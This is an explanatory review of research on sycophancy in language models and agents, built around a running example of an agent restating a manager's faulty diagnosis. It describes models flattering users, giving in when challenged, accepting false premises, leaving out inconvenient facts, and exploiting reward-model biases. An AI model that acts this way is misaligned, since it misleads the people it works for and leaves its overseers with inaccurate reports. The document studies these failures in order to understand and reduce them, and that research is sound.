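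Silence is common even among people whose job includes reporting problems upwards. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, a survey of managers in municipal services, 41% said they were often silent. The most common reason was fear, which kept 37% silent more than occasionally, followed by resignation at 32%. Managers with more than ten years' experience reported more silence from fear than newer ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group. The managers were describing their own habits, so the survey doesn't measure what share of concerns went unreported.

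Fear and resignation call for different remedies. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, explains that resigned employees would like to speak but expect nothing to change, while frightened ones weigh the risks and decide that silence is safer. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* (2026) lists some of the risks employees consider: a reputation for negativity, damaged relationships and loss of influence. Some managers add to these risks by treating dissent as disloyalty when they decide on promotions, which creates an incentive similar to the one in Prendergast's model of yes-men.

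This research is about withholding, so it is weaker evidence that subordinates actively slant their reports towards what a superior believes. The yes-men model predicts such slanting, but these surveys didn't measure it. The research still makes the human back-brief a less impressive standard for agents to meet. Encouraging people to speak up doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Understanding the Link Between Burnout and Sub-Optimal Care* cites a systematic review that found efforts to get healthcare staff to speak up largely ineffective, because the professional culture worked against them.

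### Where a subordinate's independence comes from

A commander learns something new from a subordinate's restatement only when the subordinate adds something that wasn't in the order, often local knowledge. A company commander may know which vehicles are broken, or have driven the road last week. An agent has a version of this advantage, and sometimes a better one, since it can read more logs in a minute than its manager has read all year. But it knows only what it opens and what it learned in training. It won't know that finance phoned last month about a customer who had paid twice unless somebody wrote that down. Copies of one model also share their training, so asking four of them is less informative than asking four company commanders.

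A subordinate can also discover problems by making a plan. Madison and colleagues list what a back-brief should contain, including routes, timelines, risks and any extra resources the unit needs. Working out a route, for example, usually requires finding out whether the bridge is standing. Agents write plans quickly and often well, but a plan can rest entirely on the principal's diagnosis. An agent can write "Remove the duplicate check, then run the export" without looking at the network. Its plan is independent of that diagnosis only to the extent that the agent started from the goal and checked the steps against what it found.

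Human subordinates also have something to lose if their instructions are wrong. The lieutenant has to cross the bridge, and the parent has to give the medicine to their own child, so both have reason to ask about anything doubtful. An agent loses nothing from the double billing. But a subordinate's career is also at stake, which is partly why people keep quiet. An agent has no promotion to lose, which ought to make candour easier for it, though whether it does depends on the model's training.

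Over many orders, a commander learns whose "no problems" to rely on, and a subordinate who knows this has a reason not to say it carelessly. Shattuck describes how the German army's tradition of leaving decisions to subordinates rested on trust, which depended on senior commanders knowing each subordinate personally. But acquaintance alone may not be enough. The company commanders in the study had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer were not noticeably better at matching the battalion commander's intent. With only 16 company commanders, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

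Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, ask how far machines can meet the principles behind this style of command, such as mutual trust, shared understanding and initiative. For several principles they answer "Yes and No", because it depends on the machine's abilities and role. Reputation illustrates why the answer is mixed. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last has no personal record to protect, but the underlying model does have a record. A company that runs the model on thousands of tasks could count how often its "no problems" turned out to be wrong, with far more data than any commander has on a lieutenant. The company would have to restart the count with each new version of the model.

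## Training studies: why models learn to agree and not to ask

How readily a model agrees with its users depends largely on how its developer trained it. Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good replies to instructions. Preference training comes next, and many developers then add a stage with checkable rewards, which depend on something a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests.

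Most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed preference training for sycophancy. The experiments only partly support this view. Preference training can make a model agree more, but models already agree a good deal before that stage, and some preference data makes them agree less.

### From comparisons to behaviour

A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the reply the labeller chose, y⁻ for the reply they rejected, and r for the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on each pair:

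loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is close to zero if the chosen reply scores much higher than the rejected one, and large if it scores much lower.

Suppose again that 60 out of 100 labellers choose agreement, this time when comparing the two restatements from the nightly export case without seeing the logs. If the reward model gives both restatements the same score, the average loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the scores differ by about 0.4, the gap worked out earlier. A gap of 2 raises the loss to 0.93 because it fits badly with the 40 labellers who chose the other restatement. Minimizing the loss therefore leads the reward model to a small gap that accurately reflects the labellers' mild preference.

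Training a model on that record can produce a much stronger preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses the standard method, which maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 5, the reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the agreeable restatement by 7.6. A model that started at even odds would now write it 88% of the time, although only 60% of labellers preferred it. But a model that started at 1% would write it only 7% of the time, so a model already sure of the right answer has some protection.

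The paper proves that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. For very light training, this means that the average reward must be higher for agreeing replies. Training can therefore reduce agreement even when labellers usually prefer it. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways to agree with a user. Labellers prefer nine of them to a correction by 60 to 40, but 99% prefer the correction to the tenth, which is dangerous. The tenth lowers the average reward for agreement to slightly below that for correction, so very light training makes the model agree less. Harder training makes it agree more, because it almost eliminates the dangerous reply and makes the other nine more likely.

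The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more accurate on others.

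### What labellers and reward models favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided much of the early evidence that labellers reward agreement. The study used GPT-4 to describe each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and then predicted labellers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the chance that labellers would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points. Labellers also rewarded truthfulness. The 60% in the export example is therefore a little high. With 56%, the same training would raise agreement from 50% to 77%.

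The researchers also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic trained Claude 2 with. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary training, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. But they suggest that an agent's objection will get a higher score if the agent cites the logs than if it only expresses doubt.

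Agreement is often correct, so a labeller who prefers it may be rewarding a right answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the validity of users' claims as well as the replies. Labellers preferred the more agreeable reply in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

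Much of this preference concerned valid claims, where agreeing was appropriate. The datasets differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So it matters whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward from data in which most of the claims are valid. Managers are probably right about their own systems more often than not, so an agent could learn to trust their diagnoses even from sensible labels.

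The candid restatement in the export case is also at a disadvantage because it admits uncertainty about the note and is long. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard leaderboard. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy in preferring those answers to wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. On mathematics questions, several newer reward models also penalised long correct answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an older bias towards length.

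These were answers to test questions, and doubting one note in a repository differs from doubting the whole answer. Still, training against such scores would tend to produce short, confidently worded restatements.

### When agreement appears in training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They took three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each training stage, and ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every copy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

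One of their measures, which is close to the problem with restatements, was how often models' replies accepted questionable assumptions in the subjective statements they were given. Most of the models did so at high rates straight after pretraining, and later training stages changed this little. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct guidance, by contrast, increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning. An agent that repeats the manager's diagnosis may therefore have learned to do so before anybody rated its replies. Most text continues from the assumptions it starts with, so a model trained to predict text would plausibly do the same.

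These results don't completely rule out preference training as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues couldn't measure what those models had passed on. The largest of the three models tested also has only eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in OLMo 3. The researchers challenged the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

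OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without needing a separate reward model. For about half of the pairs, they took the chosen reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. They assumed that the larger model would usually write the better reply, but it was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when challenged.

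The sycophancy is very hard to find in the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. Chosen replies agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. In pairs where only one reply endorsed the user's premise, that reply was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true, but only 10.6% if it was false. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most suspicious did not reduce the sycophancy.

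The difference between the two teacher models predicted the result much better. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on replies from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. When Qwen3-32B supplied the chosen replies, the student gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6%, well below its level before training. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone produced less than half of the increase that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected replies matters too.

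This complicates the account in which labellers reward agreement and a reward model passes on their preference. The student models became more sycophantic after training on pairs that looked neutral individually and showed no preference for agreement overall, so a developer who checked the data for flattery would have found very little to remove.

The two studies examined the same OLMo 3 model and reached quite different conclusions. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark that also challenges correct answers, the sycophancy rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. Their test used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections, while Blank and colleagues challenged each answer once. A model that already gives in to strong pressure has less room to get worse, which probably explains part of the difference. Both studies found that preference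 training slightly reduced this type of sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose developers had used GPT to judge replies from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training seems to depend heavily on where the preference pairs come from.

### What users like

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a model agreeable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted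 the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

The sycophantic chatbot also left participants with a more distorted view of the dispute. In the live conversations, they felt about 25% more "in the right" than participants who talked to the other chatbot, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, a warm reply and a machine-like one had no significantly different effect on these judgements, so a dry restatement with no compliments could plausibly mislead a manager just as much.

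Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, where a person may never find out that they were wrong. A manager whose customers are billed twice will find out, and may then wish the agent had objected. But if the manager rates the agent's restatement when it arrives, that rating will go into the training data before anyone is billed.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In training it, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

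Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it trusted the users and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

This is the clearest case in a widely used product, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It fits a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ratings will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also does the rating. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. In a later controlled test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate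 agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. Agents that work for the same manager every day often have access to much more information about that person than a short profile contains.

### Acknowledging instead of asking

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, investigated whether training makes an agent less likely to ask when it is unsure what its principal wants. They took conversations between people, stopped before each turn by a teacher, persuader or emotional supporter, and had a language model write that turn instead. They then counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more information; and acknowledgements, such as "I understand", which only signal understanding.

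For the emotional support conversations, they also compared Mistral 7B, a small open model, before and after preference training:

| Share of turns containing the act | Human supporters | Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | Mistral after preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

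Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding acts, but in this comparison the total rose from about 33% to 36%. The model asked fewer follow-up questions, while its rate of acknowledgement rose from roughly the human rate to well above it. Clarifying questions remained rare. For all three acts, the model's timing matched the human supporters' timing less closely after training.

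We would expect this pattern from a model learning to confirm without checking, but the result isn't firm. The margins of error for follow-up questions before and after training overlap, and those for acknowledgements just touch. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, follow-up questions fell from 15.2% to between 11% and 12%, depending on the method, but acknowledgements also fell slightly. The decline in follow-up questions is therefore better supported than the rise in acknowledgements.

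Shaikh and colleagues would count repeating what someone has just said as an acknowledgement, and restating it to check one's understanding as a form of clarification. An agent asked to restate a task could do either. It is mostly acknowledging if it replies, "Understood. You want the nightly export to run faster," but clarifying if it asks whether the manager wants the check removed from one export or from the shared code.

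Raters' preferences offer one explanation for the missing questions. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures count all questions, including idle ones. But preference datasets usually have raters compare single replies, and the benefit of a good question appears only in the next turn. If one reply edits the export and another asks which export the manager means, the rater sees a finished job next to an unfinished one, and doesn't see that the first reply may have edited the wrong export.

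When instructed to clarify and follow up, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, up from 11% and well above the human rate, but the timing of its questions hardly improved. The models tested were old and were playing a therapist, but more recent agents in *AM-Bench* also seldom asked about unclear limits on what they were allowed to do.

### Changing the reward

Developers can replace human labellers with an AI judge that follows written criteria, but those criteria can still favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model to satisfy each value or its opposite. Models trained towards the values agreed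 inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge.

That effect is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that training a model for a trait as harmless-sounding as supportiveness can make it agree more.

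Correcting the reward model is also difficult. Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty on hedged answers by removing a single pattern from the reward models' internal activity, but they class sycophancy among the biases that are hard to fix this way. Biases can also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that a model trained to exploit only a reward model's preference for length also became more sycophantic, and that a model trained to exploit only the preference for sycophancy also wrote longer answers. A developer who suppresses one of these biases needs to check that the model hasn't learned to exploit the other instead.

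Training with checkable rewards after preference training did not clearly reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's tendency to give in when challenged stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues found that its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, the largest increase of any stage for that model on that benchmark. Tülu 3's rose by 1.5 points. Checkable rewards ought to avoid the problem, because a test suite's results don't depend on whether the user was right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that a checkable reward that favours agreement is badly specified.

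It isn't clear why OLMo 3's agreement rose so much. Neither study found that checkable rewards removed existing sycophancy, which makes sense if the checks never tested for it. Checking a mathematical answer doesn't test whether the model responds appropriately to a user's political views, or whether it tells a manager when the diagnosis is wrong.

Such checks may discourage agents from asking questions. If a training task has no user to reply, an agent that stops to ask which export the manager means will fail, while one that guesses will sometimes pass. A speed test has a different weakness. Removing the duplicate check saves four minutes, so it would earn some credit unless the developer also tests whether customers are billed twice.

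## Single-reply experiments: taking over the user's framing

How readily a model agrees depends on both its training and how the user words a request. Experimenters can measure the effect of wording by changing it while keeping the content fixed. In most of these experiments, the model replies to a chat message and has no task to carry out, so the results are only indirect evidence about how agents restate tasks. But these experiments isolate the effect of wording better than an experiment on a whole task could.

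### Asking and telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, such as whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine. The team rewrote each question as a plain statement, as a belief ("I believe that...") and as a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). They also put the beliefs and convictions in the third person ("The user believes that...") and added a negated form of every version, which made ten rewrites per question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions and their rewrites, 440 prompts in all, ten times each. Two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and similar signs of sycophancy.

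Replies to questions scored close to zero. The odds of scoring above any given point on the scale were about 34 times as high when the user didn't ask a question (converted from the study's log-odds estimates). The other changes mattered much less. Going from a plain statement to a belief multiplied the odds by about 2.4, from a belief to a conviction by about 1.1, and from "the user" to "I" by about 1.2.

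Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. But almost all of the rise happens between "The check is slow" and "I believe the check is slow", and the second usually expresses less certainty. The models may be responding more to the fact that somebody holds the view than to how firmly they hold it.

The direction of the main result is more trustworthy than its size. The reported gap between questions and other inputs is 24 percentage points, which would be 3.6 points on the grading scale. That is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1. The graders were also looking for excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, and a reply has less to agree with when the user has only asked a question. *SWAY* (2026) proposes a measure that needs neither a model as judge nor a correct answer, which would reduce the dependence on graders.

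The remedy in *Ask Don't Tell* is to restate the user's input as a question. In the one-step version, the model writes the question in quotation marks and then answers it. In the two-step version, a separate model writes the question, and the answering model sees only that question. In the control condition, the model repeats the user's words verbatim before answering. Compared with that control, the one-step version cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 62% and the two-step version by about 81%. Repeating the user's words and then answering "without being sycophantic" cut them by about 46%.

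So the form of a restatement can affect what the model writes next. An agent that restated the manager's diagnosis as "Is the duplicate check slowing down the export?" would have an obvious reason to consult the logs, whereas one that repeated it word for word would not. But the rewritten question prepares the model's own answer and, unlike a restatement to a principal, doesn't need anyone's approval.

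Dubois and colleagues warn that rephrasing a statement as a question can also lose part of what the user meant. In one of their examples, the claim that brief mindfulness exercises make no meaningful difference became the question of whether they do, which no longer shows the user's view. Orders are a harder case, because turning one into a question such as "Should the duplicate check go?" reopens a decision that the manager may have made for good reasons.

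The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* web summary advises users to ask whether something is true rather than say they believe it. It leaves for future work whether the effect extends to prompts with a factually correct answer. On debatable topics, a less agreeable reply isn't necessarily more accurate. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which adding an explanation, citing an authoritative source or expressing confidence also changed how easily a user could sway a model.

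### Accepting the premise

The manager's diagnosis is a premise inside a request for something else, so it is less visible than an openly stated opinion about pizza. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models accepted such premises without challenge. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, the models left the user's framing unchallenged 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had answered the same requests. The models also left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of 3,777 statements from a Reddit advice forum, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", but this test had no human comparison.

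People also accept most premises, and a colleague who questioned every one would be exhausting. The models' 88% rate should be compared with the human rate of 60%, a difference of about 28 percentage points. The same study found a larger gap, 50 points, for emotional validation. GPT-4o judged which replies accepted the framing, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

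A more revealing test used 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the writer. GPT-4o rewrote each account from the other person's point of view. The models accepted both framings in 76% of these pairs, but when they had to give a one-word verdict, they told both sides they weren't in the wrong in only 48%. The difference was largest in some of the better models. GPT-5 cleared both sides in 22% of pairs but accepted both framings in 81%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 15% and 59%.

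A model can therefore judge a dispute fairly consistently and still write a reply that accepts whichever version the user tells. Accepting both versions isn't always a contradiction, since the two accounts may differ in detail. Restatements are also free-form replies, so an agent could omit a judgement that it would give if the manager asked, "Is the duplicate check the bottleneck, yes or no?"

Cheng and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected replies in several preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and less direct guidance, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models accept questionable assumptions straight after pretraining, before any labeller has rated their replies.

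### What models assume about users

Models might agree because they misjudge what users want. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe the user's likely state of mind. For personal questions, the most common two-word phrase in their answers was "seeking validation". The models also scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1, for example that the user wants emotional support, is right, or knows more about the situation than the model. The higher a model scored the assumption that the user is right, the more its reply tended to accept the user's framing (a correlation of 0.47).

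To test whether such assumptions affect replies, the researchers changed the internal activity of two Llama models as they wrote. They represented this activity as a vector **h**, found a direction **v** along which the score for a given assumption rises, and replaced **h** with **h** + α**v**. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it.

Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted support or validation made replies more validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies only slightly less likely to accept the user's framing. Effects were also weak on factual questions and on questions that contained false beliefs about cancer. A manager with a wrong diagnosis needs a reply that challenges the premise, but the intervention is better at controlling how comforting a reply is.

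The study found that having a model score its assumptions about the user before it replied could make the reply more sycophantic. Telling an agent to begin its restatement with what the manager wants might have the same effect, although the study didn't test work instructions.

The researchers also asked people what kind of support they associated with a question, telling some it was for an AI system and others it was for a person. For questions phrased to hint at a wish for reassurance, 94% of answers named reassurance or empathy when the question was for a person, and 58% when it was for an AI. For posts that asked whether the writer was in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the norms of human conversation and don't provide the greater objectivity that people expect from AI.

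The gap is real, but more than half of the answers about AI still named reassurance or empathy, so a model that assumed users wanted these would often have been right. The groups also answered slightly different questions, since one imagined asking and the other interpreted what somebody else wanted. A manager with a slow export presumably doesn't want much comfort in either case.

### Uncertainty, evidence and complacency

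An agent might repeat the manager's diagnosis for reasons other than seeking approval. It might be unsure of its own diagnosis, treat the manager's opinion as evidence, or never question the request. These explanations predict different restatements in the export case.

| Explanation | When the agent would repeat the diagnosis | What should change the restatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Even when the logs clearly contradict it | A sign that the manager welcomes criticism |
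| Uncertainty | Mainly when the logs are hard to interpret | Clearer evidence |
| Reasonable updating | When the manager probably knows something that isn't in the logs | Learning that the manager was guessing |
| Complacency | Whenever the request contains a diagnosis, whoever made it | An instruction to check it |

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, make the case for uncertainty. They borrow a distinction from social psychology, where people yield to others either to keep the peace or because they are unsure and think the other person knows better. To measure a model's uncertainty, they asked it the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers:

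H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that went to each option

H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then had the model answer once more, suggested a new, incorrect option, and recorded whether it switched.

On economics questions, the seven models switched on average 10.1% of the time when H was 0 and 37.6% when it was higher. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7% to 77%, and GPT-5.4's from 5.5% to 21.9%. Anyone who ignores uncertainty will therefore attribute too much of the switching to sycophancy.

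The overestimate is modest, though. Counting only the questions on which models were certain lowers the average switching rate from 12.6% to 10.1% in economics and from 31.3% to 29.0% in medical diagnosis. Across the four subjects tested, the relative reduction is between 7% and 20%. Guo and colleagues call the remainder pure sycophancy, but that label is too strong. The prompt in the main experiment only invited the model to consider another option, so a model could switch without any user opinion to please. Models did generally switch more when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of economists, but that could reflect respect for evidence as well as deference.

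*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Huang and Zhang tested eleven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mainly on short moral dilemmas. They matched each conversation with a copy that lacked only the user's objection, so they could subtract the changes in answers that would have happened anyway. In the ten models they analysed this way, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved answers about 40 percentage points more on dilemmas where the model's own verdicts were divided than on those where it had always given the same verdict.

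Claude Sonnet 5 changed even consistent verdicts 17.5 points more often than in the matched copies. Dilemmas with consistent verdicts were common enough to account for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Opinions didn't move Opus 5 at any level of uncertainty, so a leading model needn't have this weakness, at least on these dilemmas.

Huang and Zhang also compared users who state an opposing opinion with users who dispute an answer without offering another. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. The manager in the export case states an opinion, so a test that only asks a model whether it is sure of its answer would be a poor way to choose an agent for that manager.

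In that case, the logs leave little doubt about the bottleneck, so the switching rates for answers the model is certain of are the better guide to whether the agent would keep its own diagnosis. The agent has less reason to be certain about the maintainer's note on finance, because it can't tell whether the note is still current. The manager's confidence might be enough to make it drop the subject.

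Like Kim and Ryu's subordinates, a model that moves towards somebody else's opinion may be updating reasonably on the information in it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate this from sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three versions of the same prompt. One contained no opinion, one said that a named stranger expected the outcome, and in one the user expected it. If a model moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the stranger's, they attributed the difference to sycophancy.

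Models differed greatly in how much it mattered whose opinion they were given. If each model's average shift is applied to an estimate of 50%, GPT-4o mini would move to about 58% when the opinion was the stranger's and 60% when it was the user's, so roughly four fifths of its shift did not depend on who held the opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 would move to 52% and 54%, and the smallest Llama model tested to about 49% and 76%.

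A stranger is an imperfect comparison. The manager knows more about the export than a stranger does, so a larger shift towards the manager could be justified. On the other hand, users who mention somebody else's opinion may be hinting at their own, in which case some of the shift towards the stranger is also sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' estimates were consistent with one another. They used a model's initial probability and its estimate of how strongly a piece of evidence pointed to the outcome to calculate the answer that Bayes' rule required. The user's opinion generally pushed a model further from that answer if it already overreacted to the evidence, and usually brought it closer if it underreacted. The researchers don't count the second effect as better reasoning, because raising an estimate that is too low tends to improve it, whatever the reason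 for raising it.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that models agree with users because they have no internal drive to scrutinize claims. They prefer the term "complacency" to "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, and a model has none to gain. By complacency they mean a tendency not to question claims or look for contrary evidence unless a prompt calls for it. This is partly a dispute about words, since many researchers already use "sycophancy" without implying a motive, but the idea has testable consequences. Germani and Spitale ran no experiments, but they propose measuring how much a model's output changes with the user's framing, how often it accepts false premises and how often it volunteers a correction.

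The one-step rewriting in *Ask Don't Tell* helps to separate complacency from updating. The user's original statement was still in front of the model, so the evidence about what the user believed hadn't changed. A model that was only updating on that evidence would have had no reason to agree less after turning the statement into a question. A complacent model would, because a question calls for an answer. (The two-step version can't separate them, because the answering model never saw the user's opinion.)

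The comparisons between speakers are evidence against approval-seeking as the main cause, at least in some models. In *Ask Don't Tell*, changing "the user believes" to "I believe" had a small effect, and in *BASIL*, most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's. The smallest Llama model is a clear exception. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation either, because models often abandoned answers that they had previously given every time.

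More than one mechanism is probably at work, in a mix that varies by model. When an agent restates a diagnosis that its manager mentioned in passing, complacency seems the most likely of the four to matter. It is also the most hopeful explanation, because if it is correct, the agent will report the conflict if asked to look for one.

### Why omission gets less attention

These experiments mostly score what a model writes, but a sycophantic restatement can also do harm by leaving things out. Ye and colleagues' review found relatively few studies of this kind of omission. They point out that a benchmark that tests whether a model endorses a false claim can't detect a model that chooses only the facts that favour the user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models don't clearly address such omissions.

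The experts in the same study rated quiet agreement about as sycophantic as the overt kind, so the neglect doesn't seem to come from thinking it harmless. Their average ratings were stable, but individual experts disagreed a good deal about any particular behaviour. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

Omission is also harder to score than abandoning a correct answer, which a researcher can detect by comparing two replies. Researchers can only show that a model left something out if they know what it could have mentioned, so they usually plant a problem for it to find.

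### An echoing assistant and a correcting one

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did plant mistakes in the task, though they were mainly interested in the people using the assistant. They gave 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning two faulty programs to repair. Each program trained a predictive model and contained four deliberate mistakes. The students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using an echoing chatbot for one and a correcting chatbot for the other.

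Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A helper model, which had the solutions, told each chatbot what the student appeared to have misunderstood. Like the agent that has read the export logs, both therefore had information that counted against the user's diagnosis. The echoing chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic. The other had no special instructions and tended to correct the student anyway.

With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all the faults would have produced. With the echoing one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They also followed unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with the echoing chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one. After using the echoing chatbot, their beliefs about the program were less accurate when weighted by confidence, although they didn't hold significantly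 fewer correct beliefs.

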